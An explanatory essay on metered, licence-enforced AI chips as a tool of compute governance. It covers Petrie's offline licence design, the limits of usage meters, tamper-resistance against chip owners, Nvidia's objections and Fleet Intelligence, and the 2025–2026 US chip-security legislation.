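In Petrie's design, the chip loses any use left on its meter when the power goes off. An owner who restarts a chip halfway through a 30-day licence loses 15 days of use, but can't exceed the limit by restarting. To keep the meter reading while the power is off, the chip would again need memory that the owner can't overwrite.

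The licences have no expiry date, so owners could save them up in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more only after receiving a signed statement from the chip that it has used its earlier licences.

### What a month's licence allows

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so assume that it reaches 40% of this speed on average. With 86,400 seconds in a day, it performs

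> 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

A 30-day licence for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second has to cover about 10²¹ operations. If the chip compares its meter with the allowance once a second, it can exceed the limit by at most 10¹⁵ operations, or a millionth of the allowance.

Petrie would count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can track them and they closely approximate running time. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. A cycle quota limits running time more than the amount of computation. If the clock keeps ticking while the chip waits for data, an owner who raises utilisation from 40% to 80% gets twice as many operations from the same licence.

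A quota for each chip also doesn't limit the size of a training run. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is about what 100,000 of these monthly licences would allow. A developer with 100,000 chips could reach that threshold in a month without any chip exceeding its quota, and one with 10,000 chips could do so in ten months. To cap the run, the regulator would have to limit how many licences it gives each developer, or how many chips a developer can connect. To enforce a limit per developer, the regulator would need to know who owns which company.

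### Why the meter can't recognise a workload

O'Gara and colleagues list what a chip could measure, based on the RAND report:

| What the meter counts | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of a model's weights, its intermediate results and batches of training data |
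| Data sent between chips | Training or running a model on several chips |
| Data sent to the rest of the server | Saving a model in training, distributed training, loading data |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the chip is used |

None of these measurements identifies the purpose of the work, so a limit based on them, like a gateway's call budget, restricts how much a chip does but not what it does. Training a model and answering users' questions with it are both mostly matrix multiplication, and both can involve heavy traffic between chips. A meter reading of 10²¹ could come from a month of weather forecasts or a small part of a dangerous training run.

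An owner can also shift work to something the meter doesn't count, for example from floating-point to integer units. Counting several things at once makes this harder. Petrie does not try to distinguish between workloads, since he aims only to switch whole chips on or off. He expects his firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise mining workloads.

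A more ambitious proposal would put a second processor next to the chip to inspect its work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced this idea, known as flexHEG, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). They developed it in the three-part *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each chip would sit in a sealed box with a supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. That processor could count operations, enforce licences, limit the size of a training dataset or check a model's architecture. The paper describes these sealed modules as conceptual. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne consider building them into new chips, retrofitting them to existing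 ones, or changing only firmware or software.

### An owner who can open the chip

Bypassing the check on a phone's lockbox does not help a thief, because the lockbox still withholds a secret he needs. But an AI chip's arithmetic units can multiply numbers without a secret, so the chip keeps working if its owner disables the circuit that halts it or cuts the signal that the meter counts.

Petrie concedes that licences enforced by firmware alone are open to physical attack. His main defence is that a frontier model needs thousands of chips, and an attack that takes expensive equipment and delicate work on each one may be too slow or unreliable. A software attack is more dangerous because it can spread to every chip with little extra effort. Anyone who steals the regulator's signing key can issue licences. A flaw in one signed version of the firmware can also remain indefinitely on chips whose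 owners never install a later version. The regulator can refuse these owners new licences, but a chip can run without one if its licence check no longer works.

The argument from scale is weaker than it looks. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. These reports show that people will modify such hardware in bulk when it is profitable, although the assembly lines did not have to defeat a security feature. An AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a workshop that could unlock one for a few hundred would probably have many customers.

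Better hardware would make attacks harder. A chip could compare several meters and discard the rest of its allowance if their readings differ. An enclosure around the chip could detect intrusion with a mesh of fine wires, or with radio waves whose reflections change when someone drills a hole. If it detected a breach, the enclosure would erase a key that the chip needs to start, so the chip would depend on a secret after all. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a thin explosive-like layer that would burn the chip.

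One design protects a chip even when it has no power. It calculates the key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in the enclosure, so damage to the enclosure changes the key. But much of the research on such defences concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let the heat out.

How much protection a chip needs depends on whether its owner minds being caught. CNAS distinguishes owners who would spend little on an attack and fear discovery, owners who would spend a lot but still want to hide it, and owners who don't care whether they are caught. Seals that show tampering, combined with surprise inspections, could deter a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips, but would not deter a government that has already decided to break an agreement. Inspections also matter because a chip's signed statement about its meter may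 be false if the owner has extracted the chip's key, as researchers did with enclaves in 2025.

### Chips already in use, and the cost of new ones

Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could write robust licensing firmware in about six months and deploy it within a year. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already verified its firmware and blocked older versions, though Petrie could not tell whether the chip had enough free memory to record used licences. CNAS expected leading firms to need 18 months to four years for a properly secured version.

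An update reaches only the chips whose owners install it. If governments can't compel owners to do so, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future purchases. These incentives would work on ordinary cloud companies but not on smugglers, who have no warranty to lose and good reason to keep the old firmware. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep selling chips without the mechanism, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of these chips grows with every year of delay. They assume that an AI chip lasts around three years, so a licensing scheme introduced today would have little control over the illegal market until the existing chips wore out.

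O'Gara and colleagues think that the extra parts may add little to the price of an expensive chip. Running costs may be a bigger obstacle, because a sealed enclosure keeps technicians from repairing the chip and a false alarm can interrupt a training run. Even if each chip raised one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

Manufacturers need a reason to bear these costs. A later paper from CNAS (2024) proposes that the US government exempt chips with certain security features from new export restrictions. Manufacturers could then sell those chips to customers the restrictions would otherwise rule out.

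### The power to refuse a licence

Whoever issues the licences can shut down a customer's chips by refusing to renew. Petrie counts this as an advantage, because a regulator could halt chips more widely if someone discovered a very dangerous capability. But a hospital or foreign ministry that runs on licensed chips would depend on an office in another country, whose government might refuse a renewal over a trade dispute.

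Offline licences give the customer some notice. The regulator can't disable a chip while its licence is valid, so a customer with 30 days left has 30 days to appeal or find other chips. Longer licences or a stock of unused ones extend this time, but they delay an emergency shutdown equally.

The power to grant licences can also be divided. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. If all three regulators must sign, one stolen key is not enough to issue a licence, but any one regulator can shut the customer down by refusing to sign. If two of three are enough, no regulator can grant or block a licence alone. Governments would still have to agree on who the three are.

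### Nvidia's warning about back doors

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects built-in controls. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia argues that any such control is a single point of failure and would help hackers. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

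CNAS had already answered the comparison with spyware by pointing out that a licence check needs neither secret monitoring nor a backdoor. An owner can know exactly what the check does and when the licence will run out. But the system could still have a single point of failure. An attacker who found a way to trigger the halting circuit could stop thousands of chips at once, and the regulator's signing key would be a target for intelligence services.

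Nvidia also has sales to protect, since customers who suspect a hidden switch may buy elsewhere. Shortly before it published the statement, Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. This commercial interest doesn't make the technical objection wrong, but it helps to explain why Nvidia has been more willing to accept software that only reports.

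### What chips do today

Some parts of a licensing system are already in commercial use. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. These licences control whether a function is available, while the proposals for AI chips would also meter the owner's usage.

Location checks are more developed than other mechanisms. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 that researchers had demonstrated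 the method on H100 chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, explains that location checks are ahead because they use functions that advanced chips already have, while other mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure.

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Chips from the two newest generations also confirm their identity cryptographically. The data includes how heavily each chip is used, so Fleet Intelligence has something like a meter, but it has no allowance or throttle. According to Exame (2026), Nvidia says that the software does not change how the chips operate and that its chips have no remote shutdown.

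The tool was voluntary at first. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring it for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply.

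US legislation has moved in the same direction. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Its supporters said it would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the committee's version did not require manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms.

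By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that this version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill was not yet law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

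Neither kind of monitoring would limit how much a chip computes. But the bill that the committee passed in March would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, which could include metered licences.
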